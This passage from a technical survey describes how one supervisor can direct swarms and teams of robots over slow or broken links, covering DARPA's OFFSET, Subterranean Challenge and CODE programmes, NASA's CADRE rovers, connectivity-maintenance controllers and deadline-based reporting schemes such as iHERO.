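A supervisor can steer such a group by broadcasting a direction for all the robots to follow, by driving one robot as a leader that the others follow, or by driving a "predator" that the others avoid. *Human-Swarm Interaction* (Kolling, Sycara and colleagues, 2013) cites earlier work in which leaders were better at moving a flock that stayed together, while predators could split it into subgroups. Leaders and predators both need continuous control, so they are poorly suited to a slow link.

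Kolling and colleagues tested two methods that need only occasional commands. Thirty-two people directed simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots in a search task. With selection control, they marked a group of robots on the screen and gave it a new behaviour. With beacon control, they placed a marker in the environment, and any robot that came within range switched to the behaviour attached to it. Selection generally worked better and scaled better to large swarms, but it requires the supervisor to know where the robots are. A beacon can be broadcast into an area without any position data, which makes it better suited to a poor link.

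Yadav and colleagues studied a case in which the supervisor cannot command the swarm, as with birds near a runway, and instead commands a helper robot that works like a sheepdog. Twenty-four people in virtual reality tried to herd 25 simulated animals into a pen within 90 seconds. In one condition they drove the helper with a joystick. In the other they chose from a few commands, such as circling the flock to the left or right, driving it forward or stopping, and the helper planned its own path.

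For the drive command, the helper heads for a point behind the flock:

target = M − (R + d) × u.

The helper aims for a point on the far side of the flock from the pen, in line with the pen and the flock's centre. The distance from the centre to this point is the flock's radius, measured to the farthest point on its boundary, plus a safety margin. If the centre is 50 m from the pen, the radius is 8 m and the margin is 3 m, the helper aims for a point 61 m from the pen. The software recalculates this point as the flock moves.

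People penned about 20 animals with the commands and 10 with the joystick. They also rated their workload lower with the commands (9.66 against 11.87 on a 21-point scale), but 10 of the 24 preferred the joystick, and 14 suggested combining the two. A drive command stays in force until the person sends another, so it should need far less traffic than a joystick. The experiment did not test this, because it had no communication delay. The helper also knew every animal's position at all times, which would be difficult in the field.

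### Waiting for a swarm to settle

A swarm, unlike a single robot, can do better if the supervisor leaves it alone for a while, because its members need time to agree after each command. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, call this neglect benevolence.

In one simulation, a person broadcast a direction to 40 robots. Each robot's compass had a random error, so at first they set off in different directions. Every two seconds, each robot replaced its heading with the average of its own and its neighbours' headings. Suppose three robots are ordered north and set off 40° to the left, 10° to the right and 60° to the right of it. If all three can sense one another, they all head 10° to the right of north after one round. Agreement takes more rounds in a larger swarm because information has to pass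 from neighbour to neighbour. Each new order brings back the errors and restarts the process, so a supervisor who corrects the swarm too often can keep it from ever settling.

The averaging makes the robots agree, but not necessarily on the right direction. The supervisor in the three-robot example may want to correct the remaining 10° error, but must judge whether a more accurate heading is worth the renewed confusion.

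Walker and colleagues used this swarm to test how delay affects group control. Twenty-one people used it to search an open area of 100 by 100 m for 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at the same time, which gave people a reason to keep the swarm together. They could set a direction, stop the robots, or turn on rules that pushed apart robots less than 1.5 m from each other and drew together those more than 3 m apart.

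Everyone did the task under three conditions. One had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the swarm and reports took 10 seconds to come back, so people saw the effect of an order only after 20 seconds. The third had the same delay but added a predictive display, which drew a faint shadow ahead of each robot to show where it would be by then. The software calculated the shadow from the robot's last reported heading and its constant speed of 0.5 m/s. It did not predict beyond the moment when the person's latest order would take effect.

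| Average result | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictive display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.86 | 16.71 | 18.86 |
| Coverage of target-rich areas (m²/s) | 1.47 | 0.98 | 1.24 |
| Commands issued | 27.81 | 17.76 | 18.86 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

Delay significantly reduced the number of targets found and coverage. With the predictive display, neither differed significantly from the results without delay. Walker and colleagues conclude that the display removed the effect of delay, but with 21 people the test could have missed a moderate remaining loss. Going by the averages, the display recovered about two-thirds of the lost targets and about half of the lost coverage.

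Connectivity measures how well the robots' links to their neighbours hold the swarm together. It was higher with delay, apparently because people waited to see what one order had done before giving another. This supports neglect benevolence, though indirectly, since the experiment did not assign different waiting times. A well-connected swarm was not enough to find more targets, because people with the delay and no predictive display still found the fewest.

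Prediction was relatively easy here because the robots moved at a constant speed over open ground and all kept reporting their positions. In a mine, where robots turn corners, stop at obstacles and drop out of contact, a simple projection would soon be wrong.

### A hundred robots in a mock town

DARPA tried group command outdoors in its OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) programme, which aimed to have one person direct up to 250 small ground robots and drones in a city. Two industrial teams built systems for it and took them to military training towns. The final exercise was at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) reports on the people who commanded one team's swarm.

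*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) reports that the team had 44 ground robots and 139 drones, all cheap commercial models costing from about $750 to $3,900. The robots searched the town for printed tags that stood for clues, civilians, bombs and enemy fighters. Some tags could disable a robot over Bluetooth until a "medic" revived it.

The commander worked in a building with no view of the swarm, wearing a virtual reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model. The team had done much of the work beforehand by preparing a mission plan in phases, typically to gather information, find an important target and then secure it. The commander loaded the plan, started each phase with a signal and used plays to respond to whatever the robots found.

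A play, which the team called a tactic, is a prepared group manoeuvre that the supervisor selects and adjusts with one command. The play for inspecting a building needed four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and a fifth with a downward-facing camera for the roof. The commander could point to a building, and software called the dispatcher then picked the nearest free drones with the right cameras. Each drone planned its own route. Other plays included surrounding an area, following another robot and exploring indoors. In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback in American football, who picks a rehearsed play and makes small changes to suit the conditions.

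The commander could also choose the vehicles individually, but this took longer and was easier to get wrong. One commander described having to pick only simulated drones from a list that also included real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger people near the real ones.

All of this depended on a private LTE network, the technology behind 4G mobile phones. Each vehicle sent its position and condition to a base station, and the dispatcher passed the information to the commander and the other vehicles. Vehicles needed a direct line of sight to the base station, so those behind buildings regularly lost contact and those indoors had no contact at all. Two drones side by side could not exchange positions unless both were connected, which made collisions more likely. The other team, from Northrop Grumman, used a mesh network in which robots could communicate directly. *From Warfighting Needs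 to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes that system.

Adams and colleagues had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it of little use outdoors, because the images were poor, bandwidth was limited and vehicles were often out of contact. The commanders at Fort Campbell therefore worked mainly from icons, each showing a vehicle's type, equipment, battery level, current task and connection.

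### How hard the commanders worked

Two commanders took turns, and the researchers collected workload data during twelve shifts. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded background noise. Neural networks turned these measurements into estimates of mental, physical, hearing and speech workload. Every five seconds, these estimates were combined with a value for visual workload into an overall score from 0 to 100. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander to rate workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

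Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) were in the overload range, equivalent to 31 minutes out of nearly 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the twelve shifts but never lasted longer than 4 minutes 15 seconds at a stretch. Neither commander's score fell low enough to count as underload.

The timing of the peaks is more informative than the average. Starting a prepared plan took the commander little effort, but finding out what had gone wrong with individual vehicles took a lot. The longest overload came while the LTE network was failing and the team was restarting the system with just 30 simulated vehicles. The highest score, 70.23, came on a day with official visitors, when the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were stuck over the launch area and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been put out of action. Later that morning, another overload lasted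 more than three and a half minutes while the commander worked out how many vehicles were still active and which drones needed new batteries.

The exact percentage is less certain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from the average in a model of a different task, although looking at the display was a large part of the job. The noise meter often failed, and they replaced its bad readings with random values drawn from the good ones. Stress also seems to have raised the physical workload estimates by affecting heart rate and breathing. These problems could have made the total too high or too low, but the peaks still fit the recorded events.

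Some reported robot counts include simulated vehicles. On the visitors' day, one commander sent out 74 different physical vehicles in the first 35 minutes and 103 vehicles over the whole shift. Only 91 physical vehicles were available, so at least 12 of the 103 were simulated. The team's largest line-up of physical vehicles, 140, had two commanders. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports up to 250 vehicles deployed at once, which must include simulated vehicles because the whole fleet had only 183 physical ones. Taranta and colleagues report a larger physical demonstration, in which one user controlled 84 air and 90 ground vehicles.

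Adams and colleagues answer yes to the question in their title. Their evidence supports this for highly trained people with prepared plays and a working network. Both commanders had helped to develop the system since 2017 and used its interface for several hours a week. While one person commanded the swarm, other staff watched for safety, changed batteries and revived drones that had been put out of action.

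Brief losses of contact with single vehicles were normal, and the robots carried on with their tasks, but failure of the whole network was much worse. In one shift, repeated LTE problems kept the team from flying its physical drones as planned for about an hour and a half. One commander recalled another occasion when the vehicles' reports were at least half a minute late and the team kept sending orders anyway, which the commander called "flying blind". With a delay of half a minute, a drone moving at 5 m/s would be 150 m from its displayed position.

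One command can launch a hundred drones, but drones in large groups can block one another. Satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 m, so the team left 5 m between vehicles in the launch area. When many plays started at once, drones obstructed one another's routes and had to hover while they searched for new ones, which drained batteries that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. The commander could move a blocked drone upwards or give it a new order, but this again meant controlling vehicles individually.

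### Faults that a group display can hide

A display that summarises the group can hide members that are in trouble. If 95 robots have 80% of their battery left and five have 5%, the average is still 76%. Yadav and colleagues had a similar problem when stray animals shifted the calculated centre of their flock, so they had the software leave out groups of fewer than three. This made the flock easier to steer, but a supervisor who sees only that centre would not notice that two members had wandered off.

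Supervisors are also not very good at spotting such losses by watching the whole swarm. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and people had to name its colour and rate their workload. The number of drones varied between clips because real swarms change size as robots fail, leave or join.

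In the first study, 16 people saw swarms of 4 to 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two each time. Workload at a given size was generally the same or lower if the swarm had just grown, and the same or higher if it had just shrunk. Hunt and colleagues suggest that small increases help people adjust, while the effort of watching a larger swarm lingers after a small decrease. In the second study, 18 people saw 8 to 24 drones with larger changes. The same workload pattern appeared with changes of four but not with changes of eight or more, when accuracy instead fell after increases and improved after decreases.

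The researchers call the results for small changes modest. The participants also only watched the drones and did not command them. Hunt and colleagues point out that software could often detect a real drone failure. Their advice to add robots gradually where possible is sensible, but a poor link may not allow it. If twenty robots regain contact at once, the swarm on the screen grows even though no robot has joined.

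The best way to avoid hiding faults is to show the group and its exceptions together. The display can give the lowest battery level as well as the average, and mark any robot that has strayed, stopped or gone silent. Robots can check themselves and send details only when something is wrong, which saves bandwidth. But a dead robot can't report its own failure, so each one also needs to check in regularly. If a hundred robots each send a 2-byte check-in every minute, the total is about 27 bit/s before addressing and lost messages, which even the slow acoustic link might carry.

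The OFFSET display always showed how many vehicles were available, announced failed plays aloud and let the commander inspect any vehicle. Hunt and colleagues note that people often still need access to individual robots to diagnose faults.

Someone still has to deal with each fault after it is shown, and small demands add up in a swarm, as they did for the operator in the Swiss quarry. If each robot needs one minute of individual help every two hours, 120 robots take up all of one person's time. One person can therefore command a larger group only if the robots can handle more of their own problems.

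Adams gives the example of the OFFSET drones, which could call for a replacement when their batteries ran low, without involving the commander. If a hundred drones each needed replacing every 20 minutes, a commander who handled every swap would have to arrange one every 12 seconds.

Group command also makes mistakes more serious, because a wrong order affects every robot in the group. One OFFSET commander reported high anxiety at the start of each mission because a single wrong signal could have serious consequences. Delay adds to the risk, since the swarm may act on a mistake before the supervisor sees it. A system can prompt the supervisor to confirm a large order before sending it. This uses no bandwidth if the check runs on the supervisor's console.

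### Military systems in 2026

The Pentagon wants to replace the prepared menu of plays with ordinary language. In January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, joined the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in launching a contest for software called the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, the Warfare Group's director, said in the launch statement that people should command through "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". The software would turn such an order into instructions for each vehicle.

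Breaking Defense reports that each drone now needs at least one trained operator, who directs it constantly by remote control during all but the simplest tasks. The Orchestrator is meant to put one person in charge of many kinds of vehicle at once, including vehicles that were never designed to work together.

The contest is worth up to $100 million and runs in rounds of increasing difficulty, and companies that fail a round drop out. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* reported in November 2026 that evaluators were testing the entries live and judging whether they reduced operators' workload. The department planned to publish the results after the contest. The Pentagon has said what it wants and that testing is under way, but it has not yet reported how many vehicles one person can supervise with the software.

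Giving orders in plain language saves the supervisor from searching through menus, but it adds a step at which the software can translate an order incorrectly. According to The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, several defence officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should only translate commands and not control the drones' behaviour. OpenAI, which is taking part in the competition through a partner company, has limited its contribution to functions such as voice control. Permission for a swarm to use weapons on such an order is a separate matter.

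Ukraine's Swarmer and Pasika and China's Atlas are also meant to let one operator direct multiple drones. Public claims about the Ukrainian systems come largely from their makers, and those about Atlas come largely from Chinese state media. These sources choose which demonstrations to show, so their accounts are weak evidence of how many drones one person could supervise under jamming.

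## Letting robots work out of contact and report when they can

Designers who expect the communication link to be down for much of a mission build robots that can finish their task without it. When a link is available, the robots send what they have found and receive new orders.

Letting a robot work out of contact can be worth the loss of supervision. Suppose a tunnel is 600 m long and the radio reaches 100 m into it. A robot that stops when it loses contact can search only a sixth of the tunnel. If it keeps walking at 0.7 m/s instead, it can reach the far end and return to the entrance in about 29 minutes. The supervisor hears nothing for about 24 of those minutes but ends up with a map of the whole tunnel.

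Stopping isn't always safe, because a robot that halts under jamming near a front line stays within reach of enemy drones. A robot that keeps working out of contact also leaves the supervisor free to attend to the others, which amounts to a very long neglect time in the fan-out formula.

### The Subterranean Challenge

The 2019 coal-mine contest was the first event of the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a three-year, $82 million competition to develop robots that could search underground with little human help. The final took place in September 2021 in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, on a course with tunnel, urban and cave sections.

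*Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) describes the rules. Each team had one hour to find 40 objects, including mannequins representing survivors, mobile phones, backpacks and gas-filled rooms. A team scored a point for reporting an object's type correctly and its position to within 5 m. Teams had a limited number of attempts, which discouraged guessing. As in the coal mine, only one person could communicate with the robots. DARPA rearranged the course beforehand, put smoke machines in parts of it and added obstacles that closed a passage after a robot had gone through.

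Teams CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 both scored 23 points, and CERBERUS won because it scored its last point earlier. Team MARBLE came third with 18. Each score comes from a single run, so a gap of a few points is weak evidence that one design is better than another.

### Team MARBLE's independent robots and radio beacons

MARBLE, from the University of Colorado, sent in four robots. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* describes a plan in which two four-legged robots went first to explore and two wheeled robots followed, each carrying six radio beacons.

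Each robot located itself, built its own map, planned its route and recognised objects without outside help. When it needed a new route, it first checked the path that best continued in its current direction. If that path led to enough unexplored space and stayed far enough from places its teammates had visited, the robot took it. Otherwise it searched more widely. Settling for a good enough path kept the calculation short. Robots exchanged their past positions and plans when they came within range of one another, but a robot that met no teammates could still explore.

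Software on each robot also decided when to explore, drop a beacon or return to contact. It gave each goal a weight, added up the weights of the goals that currently supported each behaviour, and chose the behaviour with the highest total. For example, if exploring had a weight of 2 and reporting had a weight of 3, the robot would explore until it had something to report, then return to contact. In the final, reporting became a goal once a robot had three unreported objects, or had explored for five minutes with at least one. The robot then had to stay in contact until its pictures had arrived as well.

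The five-minute limit determined when a robot turned back, but the robot could report only once it had travelled back into communication range. The rule gave a robot no reason to return if it had found nothing, so silence could mean either that the tunnel was empty or that the robot had broken down.

Beacons extended the network into the course by relaying messages from one to the next, so robots had a shorter journey to get back in contact. The software chose possible drop points based on the state of the connection, the distance travelled and the turns in the passage, and the supervisor could also order a drop.

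Turns shorten a network's reach because radio fades quickly around corners. Achey, Crockett and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Modulated Adaptive Communication Improves Multi-Agent Robotic Exploration*, measured the signal between two robots in a narrow corridor. It stayed strong for 40 m in a straight line but failed soon after one robot turned into a side corridor. If every hop covers 40 m, six beacons extend a network's reach from 40 m to 280 m along a straight passage. A passage that turns every 10 m might need a beacon at each corner, and six beacons would then reach only 70 m.

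When bandwidth was short, MARBLE's network sent the most important messages first, putting reports of objects ahead of maps and giving video low priority. Each robot combined its small messages, such as its position and its list of finds, into one broadcast every second and did not wait for a reply. The broadcast repeated the full list and included the latest data from neighbouring robots, so a single message could bring the supervisor up to date on several robots. Maps and images went separately, and the receiver had to acknowledge each piece. If the receiver stopped responding, the sender discarded further messages instead of queueing them. This avoids the kind of backlog that congested the network in *ACHORD*.

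Each robot divided space into 15 cm cubes to build its map. Whole maps were too large to send repeatedly, so at regular intervals each robot sent only what it had mapped since the previous update, and the receiver put the pieces together. A robot used its teammates' maps only to fill in cubes it had not observed itself, so a misaligned map could not mark a passage as blocked if the robot had already found it open.

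The team transferred 125.2 MB in all, an average of about 280 kbit/s over the hour. Video, which the team added late after noticing that the network had spare capacity, accounted for 51.6 MB. The 432 bit/s relay modules from the coal mine would have needed about 16 days to carry the rest.

The supervisor checked each reported object before submitting it to DARPA and could correct its type or position. The supervisor had to go through 21 reports to score the six objects that the robots' cameras recognised automatically, because five reports were repeats and ten were false alarms. The work of checking reports grows with the number of robots, even if they never need steering. MARBLE used only four robots so that one person could keep track of them.

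### Team CERBERUS's timed excursions

CERBERUS used four legged robots and a wheeled robot that trailed up to 300 m of optical fibre back to the supervisor's computer. The supervisor could set each legged robot to explore in one of two ways.

The robot could explore in two ways. In the first, it stayed within radio range and kept sending a short test signal to the base station. If several in a row went unanswered, it walked back along its path until the connection returned. In the second, it explored beyond range for a set time and then headed back. In the final, the supervisor allowed between 5 and 13 minutes for exploring, so with the return, a trip could last up to twice that time.

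If a robot walking at 0.7 m/s must turn round after 13 minutes, it can travel 546 m out, but its supervisor may hear nothing for 26 minutes. If it must turn round after 5 minutes, it can travel 210 m, and the silence may last 10 minutes. Short trips keep the supervisor better informed, but they become wasteful as the unexplored area gets farther away. If that area starts 140 m beyond radio range, the robot needs 3 minutes 20 seconds to reach it. A 5-minute limit then leaves 1 minute 40 seconds for new ground, or 17% of the 10-minute round trip. A 13-minute limit leaves 9 minutes 40 seconds, or 37% of the 26-minute round trip.

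A beacon near the edge of the explored area moves the starting point forward, which makes short trips worthwhile again. CERBERUS used only three of its eight beacons because the supervisor, who had to choose each spot, was too busy, and the robots were reliable enough to work without a connection. Tranzatto and colleagues say that more beacons could have brought reports in sooner if software had decided where to drop them.

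The team believes its short, frequent trips worked better than long ones would have, although they gave the supervisor slightly more to do. Its two half-hour practice runs offer a rough test of whether leaving radio range helps at all. On the first day, the team let one robot explore out of contact and scored 7 points. On the second, it kept every robot in range, covered less new ground and scored 6. But DARPA had rearranged the course between the runs, and the team had changed its route-planning software, so the one-point drop could have other causes.

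### Aircraft and lunar rovers

Military aircraft need similar abilities when an enemy jams their links. DARPA's CODE programme developed software for existing drones. DARPA's *Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment* says the aim is for groups of aircraft to work together under one person's supervisory control and cope with low bandwidth and broken links.

In tests that UPI reported in November 2018, a commander directed the drones until communications degraded or failed. The drones shared information, divided tasks and adapted to unexpected threats. In February 2019, six real aircraft, joined by up to 14 virtual ones, completed their mission with communications offline and without GPS, according to DARPA (2019). The agency was then preparing to hand the system over to the US Navy.

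A commander who may lose contact with the robots has to make the important decisions beforehand. DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) describes aircraft that would find and engage targets under established rules of engagement, so those rules have to be loaded onto the aircraft before the link fails.

These accounts come largely from the agency that paid for the work, and a few successful demonstrations are little evidence of how often the software would fail. The aircraft also need some communication with one another to divide tasks. UPI describes communication in the 2018 tests as minimal, not absent, so the tests are weaker evidence about drones that lose contact with one another as well as with the commander.

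NASA's three CADRE rovers will also receive a goal instead of a route. The Russian-language article *NASA отправит на Луну трёх роботов, которым не дадут ни одного указания* (2026) reports that the rovers will choose a leader, share out the tasks and change the plan together if one runs low on charge. Nobody on Earth will approve each move. The rovers will map the area as a team over two weeks, so operators mainly need a joint map back, not the stream of images a remote driver would need.

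Waiting for instructions would use up energy that a rover on the Moon cannot replace during the two-week night. In tests on Earth, the rovers replanned around unexpected obstacles. When one ran low on charge, the group paused so that they could continue together. The rover with the weakest battery can therefore hold up all three, whereas MARBLE's robots carried on when a teammate failed.

CADRE had not flown by early December 2026. It will travel on IM-3, Intuitive Machines' third lunar lander. The launch was due in late 2026, but Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* reported in November that the company was aiming for March or April 2027. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Awards More CLPS Contracts, May Send Mars Rover Engineering Model* notes that the company's first two landers reached the Moon but tipped over. The landing may therefore be a bigger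 risk to the mission than the rovers' autonomy.

### What a supervisor may learn too late

The main objection to letting robots work out of contact is that a supervisor cannot correct a failure or mistake they don't know about. In the 2021 final, two CERBERUS robots got stuck in much the same way, one out of contact and the other within range.

ANYmal 1 was walking to a new area when a moving obstacle blocked its way. After a set time without progress, its software made it retrace its steps, but the obstacle blocked that route too. Only the supervisor could cancel this recovery routine, but there was no connection. The supervisor did not realise that the robot was still working, and the robot stayed stuck for the rest of the run. It operated for only 31% of its 57 minutes on the course.

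ANYmal 4 also met an obstacle while retracing its steps, but it was still in radio range. The supervisor stopped the recovery routine and sent the robot to explore elsewhere.

A time limit on trips reduces this danger but does not remove it. If a robot with a 13-minute allowance breaks down one minute after leaving contact, the supervisor may have to wait another 25 minutes before the robot is overdue. Even then, the supervisor knows only that something has gone wrong and may have to send another robot to find out what.

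Mistakes can be harder to notice than breakdowns, because the robot may still come back on time. MARBLE's robots passed six objects that their software failed to report. The supervisor received information about three of them but was too busy to notice. The other three were in places from which the robots could not communicate, so the supervisor could not catch the error. Where there was a connection, the supervisor spotted five other objects in the robots' video that the software had missed. If a robot brings back only its own detections, the supervisor cannot use them to find what the software missed. The robot could save all its images, but somebody would have to find time to look through them.

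Supporters of autonomy can reply that a robot that stops at the edge of radio range always covers less ground, while one that continues only might break down. ANYmal 1 contributed eight of its team's 23 points despite working for less than a third of its time, and the other robots carried on without it. Tranzatto and colleagues conclude that a high level of autonomy helped make up for unreliable links.

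On this view, a robot like ANYmal 1 needs better software. One of MARBLE's robots walked under a trapdoor, detected that it had closed behind it, and marked the passage as blocked on its map. If CERBERUS's recovery routine could have done the same, ANYmal 1 might at least have looked for another way out.

This works for failures that designers have foreseen. The MARBLE robot that dealt with the trapdoor later slipped on a rock, fell over and lost track of its position. It had no software for detecting a fall or getting up again, and its errors added a long, winding corridor to the team's map where none existed. Delays also matter more in some missions than in others. A contest team loses a few points if its robot lies undiscovered for half an hour, but a real survivor could die if rescuers get the news late. Some designers therefore insist on guaranteed reporting, even if their robots explore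 less.

### Changes since the contest

Later systems mostly keep the basic method and try to make better use of the periods when robots are in contact. In *Modular, Resilient, and Scalable System Design Approaches*, Sriganesh, Maier and colleagues (2024) describe the system they built after competing in the contest with Team Explorer, which came fourth. The operator can set each robot to any level of independence from joystick driving to fully autonomous exploration. The screen offers only commands that are valid for the robot's current state, and a separate display shows the health of each software component, which can be restarted automatically or manually. These tools make it easier to help a robot in ANYmal 4's position, but they would not have helped ANYmal 1 until contact returned.

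MoRoCo's reporting deadline includes the journey back, whereas MARBLE's timer only set when a robot should turn back. Field systems of 2025 and 2026 still need a lot of supervision, as the operator in the Swiss quarry found. Ukraine has lost ground robots when communications failed, which suggests that many robots in daily use cannot yet work without a link.

Researchers are also working on where a robot should stop to report. The method from Achey and colleagues compares possible places by how long each would interrupt exploration:

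interruption = time to get there + time to send + time to return.

The sending time is the size of the message divided by the link's capacity at that place, which the robot estimates from signal strength. Suppose a robot deep in a cave has a 100 kbit/s link and is a 60-second walk from a place with an 8 Mbit/s link. Where it is, a 1-kilobyte status report takes less than a tenth of a second to send, but a 10-megabyte laser scan takes more than 13 minutes. At the better place, the scan takes 10 seconds to send, so the whole trip, including the walk back, takes 130 seconds. The robot should therefore send the status report at once and carry the scan to the better place.

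Achey and colleagues tested the method in more than 480 simulations, in which a drone scouted caves ahead of a ground robot. Exploration was up to 52% faster than with simpler strategies, such as always going back to meet the other robot. They used real robots to measure how the signal faded, but the gain in speed comes from simulation. The drone has to plan from the ground robot's last known position, which may be out of date. A robot that reports to a supervisor at a fixed base station avoids that problem, but it still has to predict the signal correctly along the way.

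## Requiring robots to stay in contact or report by a deadline

Robots that choose when to report can leave their supervisor without news for most of a mission. A supervisor who does not know where the robots are, what they have found or whether they still work cannot redirect them, send help or decide when to stop. Some designers therefore require robots to report even when doing so slows their exploration.

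If robots must report within two minutes, a supervisor who has heard nothing for three minutes knows that something has gone wrong. MARBLE's supervisor could not conclude this from silence. The deadline also limits how late important news can arrive. With a five-minute deadline, rescuers hear about a survivor at most five minutes after a robot finds one, as long as the robots keep working.

The supervisor can also send new orders whenever a robot reports. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *iHERO*, which introduced the deadline T_h, with three simulated robots in an office. One robot returned after a little over two minutes, and the supervisor told it which of two regions the team should explore first. The robots finished the bottom-left region after 341 seconds when the supervisor chose it and after 502 seconds when the supervisor chose the other. For the top-left region, the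 times were 268 and 521 seconds. Even in this small team, the order took more than a minute to pass from the first robot to the last.

### Staying in contact all the time

The strictest requirement is that robots never lose contact. Each robot can then report at any time, directly or through its teammates, and the supervisor can always interrupt it. Software on the robots has to prevent movements that would break the network while still letting the team move.

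Controllers of this kind need a measure of how close the network is to breaking. They usually compute it from the network's Laplacian, a matrix with one row and one column per robot. Each diagonal entry is the total strength of one robot's links, and each other entry is the strength of the link between two robots, with a minus sign. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is always 0. The next one, λ₂, is above 0 only if every robot can reach every other, directly or through teammates. With links of strength 1, three robots linked in a line have λ₂ = 1, and three robots that are all in contact with one another have λ₂ = 3. If one robot drifts out of range of both others, λ₂ drops to 0.

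To act before that happens, controllers treat a link as weaker the farther apart two robots are. Bernard (2025), in *Haptic Shared Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, builds on a method that gives the team a penalty, V. The penalty is close to zero while λ₂ is high, and rises without limit as λ₂ falls towards a chosen minimum. Each robot then moves in the direction that reduces the penalty fastest:

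velocity of robot i = −(dV/dλ₂) × Σ (∂A_ij/∂p_i) × (v_i − v_j)².

The sum runs over the robot's neighbours j. A_ij is the strength of the link between the two robots, and p_i is the position of robot i. v_i and v_j are entries in the eigenvector for λ₂, and (v_i − v_j)² is the rate at which λ₂ rises as that link gets stronger. The formula therefore pulls a robot strongly along a link that holds two halves of the team together, and weakly along one that other links could replace. Individual links may break and form as long as λ₂ stays above the minimum. Each robot can estimate the values it needs by exchanging messages with its neighbours, so the team needs no central computer.

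Bernard adapted this method to drones whose cameras see in only one direction, and six simulated drones kept λ₂ above the minimum. In a study with 20 people, a force-feedback handle let the person steering feel the pull of the network. When people steered one drone and the others followed, they finished sooner with the feedback. But they had to steer continuously, which a slow link would not allow.

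The rule can also trap robots. If the way round a pillar leads away from the team, the pull to stay connected may cancel the push towards the goal, and the robot stops. Once the team has split, λ₂ is 0 and small movements no longer change it, so the formula gives the robots no direction for reconnecting.

*Connectivity Maintenance and Recovery for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that plans a short stretch of movement ahead, so a robot can start going round an obstacle before it gets stuck. The software also steers separated robots back towards each other, and gives this more weight when the network has broken. In simulations where obstacles filled 20% of the space, teams of 4 to 12 robots stayed connected 95.8% to 100% of the time, compared with 48.9% to 61.3% for an earlier planner that could not restore a broken link. The researchers also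 flew eight small quadrotors around five obstacles.

These results depend on the generous assumption that each robot knows where all the others are, even those outside its radio range. In a mine, a robot that has lost contact has usually also stopped sharing its position. Two robots also count as connected whenever they are within a set distance, even if there are walls between them.

Even a perfect controller cannot increase the maximum distance a connected team can span. The 600-metre tunnel in the earlier example would need 15 robots if each hop covered 40 m, the distance that Achey and colleagues measured in a straight corridor. Fourteen of those robots would do little except relay messages. If each robot had a 2% chance of breaking down, the whole chain would stay intact only 74% of the time.

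### Meetings planned around a deadline

iHERO lets robots lose contact but limits how old the supervisor's information may become. Whatever any robot has mapped by time t must be in the supervisor's map by time t + T_h. With a deadline of 120 seconds, the supervisor always knows what every working robot knew two minutes ago.

iHERO's rule is stricter than requiring a visit every two minutes. A robot might visit the supervisor on time but bring three-minute-old information about a teammate it has not met recently, which would be too late under the rule.

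The robots meet the deadline by passing information around a ring. Each robot has a fixed predecessor and successor, and plans meetings only with those two. When two robots meet, they merge their maps, divide up the frontiers (where mapped space borders unmapped space), and agree on when and where to meet next. In a team of N robots, information from any robot reaches all the others within N meetings. The supervisor therefore doesn't have to deal with each robot in turn, because a single robot that returns can report on the whole team.

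Before they part, the two robots check whether the next meeting would leave enough time to report:

meeting time + travel time from there to the supervisor ≤ T_h + t_old.

To find t_old, the two robots list the time up to which the supervisor is sure to have each robot's information, and take the earliest. Suppose the deadline is 120 seconds and the supervisor is sure to have everything the robots learned in the first 100 seconds, so the next report is due at 220 seconds. If the two robots plan to meet at 180 seconds in a place 50 seconds from the supervisor, their report could not arrive before 230 seconds. They therefore drop the most distant frontiers from their plan until they can meet early enough, for example at 165 seconds. If even the quickest meeting would be too late, one of them has to visit the supervisor first.

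Tian and colleagues prove that this procedure always finds a workable plan and meets the deadline, provided the robots arrive at the predicted times. Real robots sometimes have to stop or go around one another, so each one also replans between meetings. It visits an extra frontier only if it can still reach the next meeting on time.

In the ring, two teammates expect each robot at a known place and time, so a missed meeting reveals a breakdown. In the CERBERUS team, by contrast, nobody realised that the stranded ANYmal 1 was still working. If a robot's successor in the ring does not arrive, the robot waits for a set period, 20 seconds in the tests, and then goes to the missing robot's next appointment. There it meets the robot after the missing one, and the two close the gap. Closing the gap takes longer if the missing robot broke down after meeting its predecessor. The missing robot's successor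 then waits 40 seconds, chooses a new meeting place and passes a message around the ring until it reaches the predecessor.

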